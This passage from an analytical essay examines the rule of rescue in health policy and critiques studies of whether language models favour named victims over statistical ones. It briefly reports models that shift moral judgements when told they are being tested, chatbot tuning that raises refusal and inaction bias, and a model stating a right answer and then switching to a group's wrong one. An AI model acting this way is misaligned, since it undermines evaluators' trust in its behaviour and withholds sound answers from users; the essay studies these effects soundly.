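| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
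| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |

Many people would accept a 1-in-20,000 risk to save a life, since they run similar risks for much smaller benefits. If a million of them volunteered, about 50 would die to save one man. Hope thinks the organiser would at least have to tell the volunteers how large the rescue party was, and that sending them might be wrong even then. A health authority that pays extra for rescue is harder to defend, because it imposes the risk on patients who never volunteered.

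In 2008 the health economists Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya raised a different objection. They accepted that a humane society should allow exceptions when clinicians decide about a particular patient, but argued that a national body decides about everyone who has or will get a disease. Most of those people are as unidentified as the patients who will lose the money. According to März and colleagues, Orr and Wolff similarly argue that all future patients are statistical at the level of policy.

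Lübbe replies that national decisions determine what doctors can offer at the bedside, so a rule that applies at the bedside must also apply to policy. She is right that a committee's refusal eventually affects a real patient. But spending money on a rescue also affects a real patient, the one whose operation the hospital cancels to pay for it.

Ontario invoked the rule of rescue to overturn a refusal to fund treatment for Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited illness. *Resources and the rule of rescue* (Sheehan, 2007) considers whether the rule could be justified by agent-relative obligations, which are duties that depend on who one is, such as a parent's duty to their own child. On Sheehan's view, as März and colleagues describe it, policymakers may have a duty of rescue to critically ill patients as well as a duty of efficiency to the public, and must weigh the two. But a public health service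 stands in the same relation to all its patients, including those it has yet to diagnose, so it has no special tie to whoever is sickest today comparable to a parent's tie to their child.

### What England decided

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments to the public health service in England, put the question to its Citizens Council, a panel of 27 members of the public. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) reports that, after a three-day meeting, six members opposed any exceptions because they thought the health service had no duty to save life at any cost. The other 21 wanted NICE to apply the rule in exceptional cases. Their list of factors included whether treatment would prevent immediate death, whether it would set a precedent for other patient groups, and whether people would think less of a society that seemed to act inhumanely, but not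 whether anyone could identify the patient.

NICE overruled the majority. According to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*, NICE reasoned that following the rule might deprive other people of care they need. In *Our principles*, NICE still rejects the rule and asks committees to consider people "who are not known and not represented".

In practice, NICE pays more for some patients than for others. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in perfect health. In 2009 it raised its limit on cost per QALY for treatments that extend life in terminal illness, which came close to favouring patients because their deaths were imminent. NICE's *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021) found no evidence that society valued treatment at the end of life more than other treatment, but some evidence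 that it placed more value on treating very severe disease. In 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life rule with a severity modifier, which gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people who stand to lose much of their future health.

| Type of treatment | Usual limit per QALY in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| Severe disease: patients lose 85–95% of their expected future QALYs, or 12–18 QALYs (weight 1.2) | Equivalent to £30,000 to £42,000 |
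| Very severe disease: patients lose more than 95%, or more than 18 QALYs (weight 1.7) | Equivalent to £42,500 to £59,500 |
| Very rare disease, in a separate programme | £100,000 to £300,000 |

The severity modifier applies whether or not patients are identified, and it does not require death to be close. A child with a disease that will kill them at 30 can qualify. So can an 85-year-old who will die this month without treatment, because they would lose nearly all the health they have left. Even after applying the modifier, NICE refused Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that would have been available to about 1,000 women, because it judged the price too high.

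The programme for very rare diseases looks much more like rescue. By 2021 NICE had appraised 13 drugs under it and recommended all of them, though it had first proposed to refuse several. Charlton points out that the largest patient group had about 250 people in the UK, and that NICE expected one treatment to go to a single patient a year. Patients and carers describe their lives to the committee, so its members may meet a large share of the people who will benefit. One recommended drug, for a fatal childhood brain disease that affected 30 to 50 people in the UK, appears to have cost around £300,000 per QALY. Charlton cites estimates that the health service produces a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000. On those figures, other patients lost 20 to 60 QALYs for each one gained from the drug.

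Charlton argues that NICE's decisions accord with the rule and that NICE has not fully explained what else justifies them, though she does not accuse it of secretly following the rule. NICE now says that the higher limit reflects the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for very small groups of patients. That is a reason to reward drug companies for research, and it has nothing to do with visible danger. But it should also apply to some extent to diseases that are rare but not extremely rare, and Charlton found that drugs for those received no such allowance. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* describes how the limit for a young adult with a very rare disease could be ten to fifteen times the limit for a slightly older person with a similarly serious but more common one. If identification explains part of that gap, NICE has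 accepted through a special programme a consideration that it rejected as a principle.

### What the public accepts when it sees the cost

The vote of 21 to 6 suggests that most people want some room for rescue even after hearing about its cost, but a panel of 27 cannot show how much they would give up for it. Surveys can measure this by asking people to choose between groups of patients. In a person trade-off, respondents might choose between helping 100 severely ill people and helping a larger number of mildly ill people by the same amount. Researchers vary the second number until the two options seem equally good. If helping 100 severely ill people seems as good as helping 170 mildly ill people, each severely ill person's gain has 1.7 times the weight of a mildly ill person's.

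The Office of Health Economics study *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* used this method with 990 people. The weight rose to about 1.7 for patients who would lose 65% of their expected future health, then levelled off. NICE gives that weight only above 95%, so the public seems to want extra help for many more patients than NICE does, but no more help than NICE gives in the worst cases. The drug industry's trade association paid for the survey and would gain from wider use of the weights, so an independent repetition would be useful.

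Even a weight of 1.7 would not justify the drill, because it would raise the value of the rescue only from 0.9 to 1.53 lives, about half the value of the equipment. The comparison is rough, since the survey compared sick people with less sick people, while everyone at risk in the mine could die. Still, the respondents set a limit on how much other patients should give up, unlike the rule of rescue in its pure form.

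Support for helping people because they are close to death is weaker. According to OHE, British studies have typically found no preference for extra spending at the end of life. This resembles Jenni and Loewenstein's finding that the preference for preventing deaths that were certain to occur disappeared when people compared both options directly. None of these studies shows what people would say about a named patient whose family was on the evening news, the kind of case in which the pressure to rescue is greatest.

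NICE held four workshops on severe disease with 23 members of the public in 2025, and is using the results to design a large survey. It plans no immediate change to its severity modifier, but the discussions led it to recommend exploring whether treatments that prevent a condition from becoming severe should get the same extra weight. Extending the weight in this way would give people not yet in visible danger some of the priority that patients now receive only once they are gravely ill.

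## Whether language models favour named victims

Officials, donors and patients can now ask a language model about such choices. Models learn from text that includes charity appeals, news reports of rescues and decades of research on identified victims. A model may therefore have learned to favour named victims, or it may only have learned that psychologists say people favour them. Researchers have trouble distinguishing these two possibilities in experiments on models.

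In the largest test so far, Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers. Many of the models gave more to a child with a name and a story, but it is much less clear that they did so because the child was identified, or that they would choose one identified life over several statistical ones.

### Sixteen models and an imaginary $5

The first experiment adapted the Rokia study. Each prompt told the model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole-dollar amount to Save the Children. One version of the prompt described Rokia or one of four similar children with other names, and the other listed statistics like those in the original appeal. After choosing an amount, the model rated how upsetting and touching the situation was and explained its choice.

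The models gave the named children $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79 (*d* = 0.223). This 27-cent gap is much smaller than the $1.66 gap in the original human experiment, mainly because the models gave generously to both groups. Individual models differed far more than the average suggests.

The table below gives results for nine of them, including separate effect sizes at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. A model nearly always produces its most probable answer at 0, but its answers can vary from one run to the next at 0.7.

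| Model | Named child | Statistical victims | *d* overall | *d* at temperature 0 | *d* at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined: always $5 against always $3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
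| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, gave the full $5 every time. They could not have given a named child more, so their score of zero does not show that they treat the two kinds of victim alike. The $5 limit can also inflate an effect size. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave named children an average of 99 cents more than statistical victims, but it gave every named child exactly $5. Because those gifts did not vary, the standard deviation was lower and *d* was higher.

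Raiyan concludes that models specialised in reasoning reverse the effect, citing GPT-5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 also reason before they answer, and all three gave more to the named child. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed no clear preference. Reasoning models appear at both ends of the table, so something else must explain much of the difference between them.

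### How much depends on a few texts

Changing the temperature reversed some models' preferences, although it should affect only how much their answers vary. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured the statistical victims at temperature zero and strongly favoured the named child at 0.7. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Kimi K2.5 has the highest score, but from only 35 trials, and its preference at temperature zero was small. These three models have the two largest positive scores and the largest negative one, but none is a good example of a stable preference.

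For most models the score comes from 130 trials, which matches five texts of each kind, each run three times at temperature zero and ten times at 0.7 (10 × 13 = 130). The published averages and effect sizes are also consistent with a model giving the same answer every time it saw the same text at the same temperature. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $2.80 for named children and $3.00 for statistical victims at temperature zero. It would have exactly those averages, and a *d* of −0.68, if it gave $2 in response to one text about a named child and $3 in response to the other nine texts. Its apparent preference for statistical victims may therefore come from a one-dollar difference on a single text.

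Identical answers are normal at temperature zero but odd at 0.7, especially from a model that answers differently at zero. If ten random draws all agree, that answer must be very probable, so the model should usually give it at temperature zero as well. The software may have stored a reply and reused it instead of running the model again. Whatever the cause, the repeated runs add little information, and each score depends on about five texts of each kind at each temperature.

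Raiyan puts the probability of such a large overall gap arising by chance at about 2 in a million, which is roughly what one gets by treating 1,850 trials as independent. If each of the 16 models counts as a single observation instead, the average *d* rises to 0.37, because each model's gifts vary less than the gifts of all the models together. But the models disagree so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.79, so 16 models are not quite enough to rule out an average of zero. The average is also of limited use to someone who consults one particular model.

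The figure of 1,850 is puzzling because the experiment had 3,726 valid trials, so the headline result appears to use only about half of them. Across all the trials, *d* was 0.243 at temperature zero and 0.096 at 0.7. Most trials used the higher temperature, so the combined *d* is about 0.13.

The paper describes its effect in one place as about twice the human average of 0.10, and in another as comparable to it. A *d* of 0.13 would fit the second description. But the comparison is not very informative, partly because the larger human studies found an effect close to zero. The standard deviation used to calculate *d* also reflects differences between individuals in the human studies, but differences between a few models and a few versions of the text in the model studies.

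### One child, eight children and three million

Experiment 7 varied the number of hungry children in Mali from one child to three million. Average gifts fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28%. The number of victims explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts, even on a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold increase as an equal step. LLaMA 3 70B's gifts fell steeply, while those of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B did not vary with the number. Comparisons such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" raised gifts somewhat at the largest numbers but did not stop the decline.

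This decline looks like compassion fade, but part of it may come from the loss of a named victim. The single child was identified as Amara, aged six, while the larger groups had no names or ages.

Raiyan's assumption that a rational donor would give more when there are more victims is doubtful here, because the prompts varied how many children were hungry without stating how many the gift would feed. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether one child or three million are hungry, so a donor who cared only about results could reasonably give the same amount each time. Giving less as the number rises is harder to defend, though a donor might think $5 is more likely to make a noticeable difference to Amara than to a national famine.

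Experiment 8 compared one child with eight at a medical centre, all malnourished and in danger of dying. The prompts gave either no personal details, some details, or a full description of each child.

| | No details | Full description | Increase | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | $3.33 | $3.60 | $0.27 | 0.25 |
| Eight children | $3.13 | $3.59 | $0.46 | 0.38 |

Descriptions helped the group more than the single child, which is the opposite of the singularity effect. Without details, the models gave the eight children 20 cents less than the single child. With full descriptions, the difference disappeared, but the models still gave no more for eight lives than for one. Majumder and colleagues found a similar result in people.

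Raiyan also used the ratings in this experiment to argue that something like distress drives the donations. In the statistical analysis, reported distress accounted for about 27% of the effect of identification, and reported empathy for another 6%. But the required format put the donation before the ratings, and a language model writes its answer in order, so the ratings cannot have caused the donation. A model that reasons privately before answering might settle on both together. For the other models, the ratings were more likely chosen to match the amount already written.

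A deeper problem with both experiments is that the model considered each number of victims in a separate prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, show how much this can matter. They asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, and fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power. Doubling the amount doubles the rating if the power is 1, but raises it by only about 15% if the power is 0.2.

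When nine instruction-tuned models rated each amount in its own prompt, the power was between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of those models rated all the amounts together, it rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. So a model can give £6 and £12 nearly the same rating in separate prompts, yet rate £12 about twice as high as £6 when both are in the same prompt. These ratings concerned money, but a model's answers about one child and eight children may show the same pattern.

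*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models can take account of the number of lives. It presented dilemmas in which saving some people meant sacrificing others. In the written versions, most models became more likely to act as the number saved rose relative to the number sacrificed. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, the probability of acting rose from 0.1 when ten people would die to save one to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. When the same dilemmas appeared as images, many models became less sensitive to the numbers. Budget decisions usually resemble the written dilemmas, since they set one number of lives against another.

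### What a name adds

Experiment 9 tested whether the name itself causes the effect, as the titles of such research can suggest. It did so by adding details about a single child one at a time, in the order age, gender, name, location and finally a full life story.

Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding her gender, name and location then lowered it to $3.27 for "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali". The full story, which described her braids, her younger brother and her trips to the village well, raised it again to $3.62. Since $3.27 was the lowest of the six averages, the child described only by age must have received at least $3.65, which is no less than Rokia received with her full story.

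Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes a victim seem more like a data point than a person. The experiment does not test that explanation, but in these prompts a name alone did not increase generosity. An age probably matters because it makes the child seem more vulnerable, as Raiyan acknowledges, and the full story describes how malnourished she is as well as who she is.

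Experiments 8 and 9 also don't test identification in the strict sense. A nameless child in a hospital bed who may die without treatment is already an identified life, because the prompt singles her out and describes her as in danger. Adding her name and favourite games makes her more vivid, but not more identified. None of the ten experiments isolated identification, which an experimenter could do by copying the Habitat for Humanity study and varying only whether the charity had already chosen whom to help.

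The largest effects came in Experiment 10, where the money was for medical treatment. A child from Appalachia in the United States, from Moldova or from Mali received far more than statistical victims in the same region.

| Region | *d* for named child against statistical victims | Average gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachia | 1.26 | $2.88 |
| Moldova | 1.14 | $2.86 |
| Mali | 0.99 | $2.80 |

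However, the two kinds of victim did not have the same need. Each named child was severely underweight, and her life was in danger. The statistical victims were large numbers of children who were poor or lacked health care, including many with serious but treatable illnesses. Someone who valued every life equally would have good reason to give more to a child who was about to die. The money would also pay for a treatment for the named child, while the statistical texts described no particular treatment.

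In Experiment 10, the models gave about $1.00 more to Rokia than to statistical victims in Mali. In Experiment 8, where both children were in equal danger, they gave only 27 cents more to a fully described child than to a nameless one. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the large effect in the medical setting came from the number of victims, the danger they were in or what the money would do, and relatively little from personal detail.

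Experiment 10 also showed a small preference for nearer victims. The Appalachian girl received $4.08 on average and the Malian girl $3.80, while gifts to statistical victims differed by only 8 cents between the two regions. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the first girl $4.53 and the second $2.76, which accounts for about two-fifths of the average difference between the girls if each of the 16 models counts equally. Several others gave $5 wherever the child lived, so they could not have shown such a preference.

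### Answering "as a person would"

In every experiment after the first, the model was told to act as a participant in a behavioural economics study and to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that gives more to Rokia under that instruction may be predicting what a person would do. That prediction would be easy, since the Rokia study is famous and nearly all the models could define the identifiable-victim effect when asked.

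Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that one of the same models, GPT-OSS-120B, behaves very differently when the prompt names the experiment. Bose gave it a version of Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which other participants all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. When the prompt presented the test as a routine group task, the model never agreed with them. When the prompt said it was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave the wrong answer 83% of the time. In some of those replies, it stated the right answer and then switched to the group's.

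The same model showed almost no framing effect (a change in choices when a prompt describes the same outcomes as gains instead of losses) until the prompt named the study, and then it showed a larger effect than people usually do. But naming a study did not always produce the expected result. The model never showed the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already spent money on it. Two LLaMA models barely conformed in Asch's test, whether or not the prompt named it. Imitation may therefore explain GPT-OSS-120B's preference for named children, which was among the strongest, but it may not explain every model's answers.

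The participant instruction in the donation experiments falls between Bose's two conditions. It mentions a study without naming it, though the text about Rokia may be enough to identify the study. The first experiment also included prompts that assigned no role, which could have shown how much the instruction matters, but Raiyan breaks those results down by temperature, not by role.

The trials missing from the headline result may be the ones in which models played participants. The published averages imply that models in those trials gave about $3.03 to named children and $2.97 to statistical victims. This is close to what models gave in a later experiment when they played participants and had no other special instructions ($3.00 and $2.83). If so, playing a participant made models less generous and reduced their preference for the named child, whereas one would expect the opposite if they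 were acting out the Rokia result. This is only an inference from averages, and a breakdown by role could easily overturn it.

It is not clear whom the models were imitating, if anyone. A later replication of the Rokia study failed, so a model that reproduces the original result may be closer to psychology textbooks than to present-day donors. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models do not respond as people do to small wording changes that alter a text's meaning, so they can agree with people on a well-known story and diverge from them when a detail changes.

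Other research suggests that models' judgements about victims depend on what they are told about the task. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared how 20 models rated military options with and without a statement that they were being tested. With the statement, 19 of the 20 gave less weight to an operation's chance of success. The relative weight given to high civilian casualties rose in 12 models and fell in 8.

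Ordinary changes in wording can also alter the amounts. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models dividing money among requests for aid typically gave $165 more to people whose hardship had structural causes than to people who had brought it on themselves. The gap rose to $280 when models were asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when they were asked who was most deserving. The ranking of models was more stable than the dollar amounts. Likewise, a finding that one model favours Rokia more than another does is probably more reliable than a finding that its preference is worth 99 cents, provided the ranking does not depend on temperature.

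A model's imaginary gift would matter more if it predicted the advice the model gives real donors. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) provides some evidence of such a link. It measured which entities five leading models preferred, then had simulated users ask the models for donation advice. All five gave advice that matched their preferences, and were more likely to refuse to recommend donations to entities they preferred less. The study did not compare named victims with statistical ones, and a preference might not carry over to advice in the same way if a model shows it only when told to answer as a person would.

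### Newer models

The newest models in the experiments included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had replaced these as their best models with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Nobody appears to have repeated the donation experiments on the new models. It is risky to assume that they behave like their predecessors, because even GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which came from the same developer, gave quite different results.

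*BAIT* (2026), a later benchmark that covers the identifiable-victim effect, tests whether models can find passages in news articles that might bias a reader, such as an account of one named child that leaves out the wider figures. It does not test whether models themselves favour named victims, so a model that recognised every such passage could still give more to the child.

*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an informal test from May 2026 in which the prompt mentioned no victim. The test used ten set-ups of seven somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and asked each an open question about where it would give money if it had some to give away. Eight of the ten put effective global health charities first. Several explicitly tried to do the most good with each dollar, the aim of the effective altruism movement. These charities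 mostly save statistical lives, since nobody can say which child would have died without a particular bed net.

The answers may partly reflect who writes about such questions online. Few people ask where to give money without already having a cause in mind, and those who do are often effective altruists. One commenter suggested a more natural prompt, in which a parent returns from hospital with an injured son, thinks of families with fewer options, and asks how to help. In a couple of attempts with this prompt, Gemini gave nothing like the earlier advice. A couple of attempts are too few to show that the son's story changed the answer, and the prompt also differed in other ways. But this prompt is closer to how people usually come to think about giving, and a model that recommends bed nets when asked an abstract question may answer differently when the conversation begins with a child.

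## What strengthens or weakens the preference in models

Raiyan examined how training and instructions affect a model's preference for named victims over statistical ones, and concluded that instruction tuning amplifies the preference, step-by-step prompting nearly triples it, and only reasoning about cost-effectiveness reliably removes it. These conclusions rest on effect sizes, which can grow without any change in the amounts given, and the average gifts often support different conclusions.

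### One model before and after tuning

The main evidence about training comes from Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, which is available both as a base model and in an instruction-tuned version.

| LLaMA 3 70B | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |

Tuning made the model give everyone much more but widened the gap by only 13 cents. At a temperature of 0.7, the gap was 75 cents before tuning and 80 cents after. The effect size nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's gifts varied less. Dividing each gap by its *d* gives a standard deviation of about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one.

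The $5 limit makes the comparison harder still. The tuned model gave every named child the maximum, so it might have shown a larger gap with a higher limit. The figures are compatible with a large amplification or with almost none.

A second pair, the base and tuned versions of LLaMA 3 8B, gives no clear comparison. The tuned version gave $5 every time. The base version often failed to answer in the required format, and its few usable answers favoured the statistical victims overall but the named child at temperature zero.

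Raiyan suggests that models learn to favour victims with stories because human raters reward empathetic answers during tuning. Even a clear difference between two versions of one model could not establish this, because tuning usually combines example answers, human ratings and safety training, any of which might matter. Tuning also changes how a model handles the experiment itself, since a base model told to act as a study participant may simply continue the text. Raiyan accepts that the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would follow several models through successive stages of tuning, with a budget large enough that none of them reached the limit.

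Results from the other models do not settle whether tuning strengthens the preference. Raiyan cites the much stronger preference of GPT-OSS-120B compared with GPT-OSS-20B, but those models differ in size, and neither is a base model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also heavily tuned assistants, but they gave more to the statistical victims, by 68 cents and 5 cents respectively.

### Better evidence about a different bias

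*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. The models and the people received the same 22 problems, of which 13 were moral dilemmas and nine set a person's own interests against those of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

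The group problems showed how much a preference for inaction can distort a model's apparent values. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

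Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, switching between two opposite wordings of a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases: a base model, a version tuned for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Since Centaur had also received further training, the biases probably come from something specific to chatbot training, although three versions of one model cannot show which part.

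None of these problems compared identified with statistical lives, but either bias could look like a preference between them. Suppose the mining authority has already ordered the safety equipment and asks a model whether to cancel the order and drill for the trapped man. A model biased towards inaction and towards answering "no" will advise against cancelling, and will seem to favour statistical lives. If the drilling team is already at work and the authority asks whether to send it home to pay for the equipment, the same model will seem to favour the identified man. Researchers can distinguish these biases from a real preference only by asking the question both ways.

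Biases can also arise before tuning. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* gives preliminary evidence that models without any fine-tuning can favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, even when this lowers absolute reward. The LLaMA 3 70B base model gave 86 cents more to the named child, a gap that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. The model may therefore have learned much of the preference from its training text, before any human rated its answers.

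### Four ways to reason about a gift

Instructions are easier to test than training, because researchers can give the same model several versions of a prompt. In Raiyan's sixth experiment, some prompts asked only for a donation, while others also told the model to think step by step before answering. One version told it to focus on the victims' feelings and daily suffering, and another on lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

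| Instruction | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning requested | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Step-by-step about feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Step-by-step about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Standard step-by-step prompting raised gifts to the named child by 26 cents and gifts to the statistical victims by only 1 cent. Reasoning about feelings made the models more generous to both. Reasoning about cost-effectiveness also raised both gifts, but raised those to the statistical victims more, by 40 cents, which closed the gap.

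The models gave more to everyone and treated the two kinds of victim about equally. That is a better outcome than Small and colleagues found in people, whose giving became consistent only because they gave less to Rokia, the identified victim. However, the prompts contained no information about costs or how many lives a dollar would save, so the models could not have calculated that equal gifts were best. They may have responded to phrases such as "maximize total welfare", which strongly suggest giving weight to large numbers of people.

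An average gap near zero could also hide opposite effects in different models. Under the standard instruction, GPT-OSS-20B gave more to the statistical victims (*d* = −1.10), Granite 3.3 8B showed no difference, and LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave more to the named child (*d* = 6.37, a figure inflated by the $5 limit). Anyone planning to use a cost-effectiveness prompt should therefore test it on their own model.

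### Does reasoning build up emotion?

Raiyan attributes the effect of the standard instruction to "autoregressive emotional scaffolding". A model's own words influence what it writes next, so a model that starts by calling Rokia's situation heartbreaking is more likely to write another sympathetic sentence, and then perhaps to choose a larger gift. People who deliberate may notice that their sympathy conflicts with the numbers, but on this account the model keeps elaborating its first reaction.

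The experiment measured only the final answers, and Raiyan acknowledges that nobody has yet analysed the reasoning to see whether it becomes more emotional as it goes on. Several features of the experiment also make that explanation doubtful.

If emotion drove the effect, the instruction to dwell on suffering should have produced the largest gap, but it produced a smaller one than the standard instruction. Raiyan could reply by adding an assumption, which may be true, that this instruction built up sympathy for both kinds of victim, while standard reasoning built it up only for the child with a story.

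The standard instruction was also less neutral than its name suggests. It told the model to consider "the impact of your donation", how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. Hart and colleagues pointed out that, of the original appeals, only Rokia's explained how the money would help. A model that considered impact could therefore have favoured Rokia because her appeal offered the clearer benefit, with no emotion involved.

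The reasoning may not have come before the decision. The prompt told models to think before answering, but the required format put the donation first, as it did in the experiment with distress ratings. A model that followed the format strictly would have written its reasoning too late to influence the donation. Some models may have reasoned privately or written an introduction before the required lines, in which case the results mix several procedures.

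Researchers could test the explanation by removing the emotional sentences from a model's draft reasoning, letting the model continue from what remained, and checking whether it still gave more to the named child. They could also rewrite the statistical appeal to describe the same benefits as Rokia's. If that eliminated the extra gap, the models had probably been responding to what the money would do.

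### Arithmetic and feelings

Another experiment tested whether a task placed before the appeal would influence the models. Some prompts began with five arithmetic problems, and others asked for one-word reactions to things such as a baby, a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one. The design came from the work on Rokia, in which people who had done arithmetic gave her less than people who had described their feelings.

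The models followed the same pattern. They gave the named child $3.35 after the questions about feelings and $2.84 after arithmetic. Gifts to statistical victims differed much less: Raiyan's published averages imply about $2.86 after the questions about feelings and $2.77 after arithmetic. The named child therefore received about 49 cents more than statistical victims after the questions about feelings, and about 7 cents more after arithmetic.

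The experiment compared a feelings task with an arithmetic task and had no group without a task, so it cannot show how far arithmetic reduces the ordinary preference. The paper's summary of remedies nevertheless describes arithmetic as cutting the effect from 0.51 to 0.08, a reduction of 84%. Elsewhere in the paper, 0.51 is the effect of the feelings task on gifts to the named child, compared with the arithmetic task. In the reasoning experiment, models that received neither a task nor a reasoning instruction had a gap of 17 cents. By that rough comparison, arithmetic reduced the gap by about 10 cents, while the feelings task increased it by about 32 cents.

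These results also do not show that the models had feelings that arithmetic suppressed, because words such as "baby" may make language about caring for children more likely in the text that follows. The required format left no place for answers to the arithmetic or word questions, so some models may have skipped the exercise and still been influenced by its words.

### Teaching a model about the effect

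In the second experiment, some prompts included the lesson that Small and colleagues had given to people, with its example of Baby Jessica. The lesson did not make the models treat the two kinds of victim more alike.

| | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | about $2.98 | about $2.63 | $0.36 |
| With the lesson | about $2.98 | about $2.45 | $0.54 |

The lesson left gifts to the named child unchanged and lowered gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents, which widened the gap between them. (The separate gift amounts are estimated from the averages at each temperature, so they do not match the gaps to the cent.) Raiyan describes this result as a close parallel to the original human one, but the people in that study gave less to Rokia and about the same to the statistical victims.

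One model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the named child less after the lesson without giving the statistical victims less. Raiyan presents this as a possible case of genuine correction. Small and colleagues called the same pattern callousness, since one victim received less and no other victim received more.

The summary of remedies is also misleading about teaching. It lists the effect as a change from 0.35 to 0.19, which looks like a reduction even though the gap grew. The first number may be the original gap in dollars, and the second may be how much gifts to statistical victims fell.

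The gap may be wider because every prompt in this experiment told the model to answer "as a person would", and the lesson then explained that people react weakly to statistics. A model could reasonably treat this as information about its role and give the statistical victims less. If so, the lesson should have a different effect on a model that is speaking for itself or advising someone. The experiment did not include either case.

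The 18-cent effect of teaching also may not be very stable. Without the lesson, the gap was 36 cents, compared with 16 or 17 cents in two other experiments that used nearly the same prompt. The main known difference is that this experiment also asked about the identifiable-victim effect by name. That small addition to the prompt, or ordinary variation between runs, may have shifted the gap by nearly 20 cents, about as much as the lesson did.

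Telling models that the preference is a mistake did not clearly weaken it more than describing it neutrally. In the third experiment, one version of the prompt said that people "irrationally" give more to identifiable victims, and that models should be consistent and put money where it would do the most good. Two other versions only described the research. The effect size was 0.27 with the criticism and 0.35 and 0.30 with the neutral descriptions, a difference that chance could easily explain. The criticism made models more generous overall but left most of the gap between identified and statistical victims.

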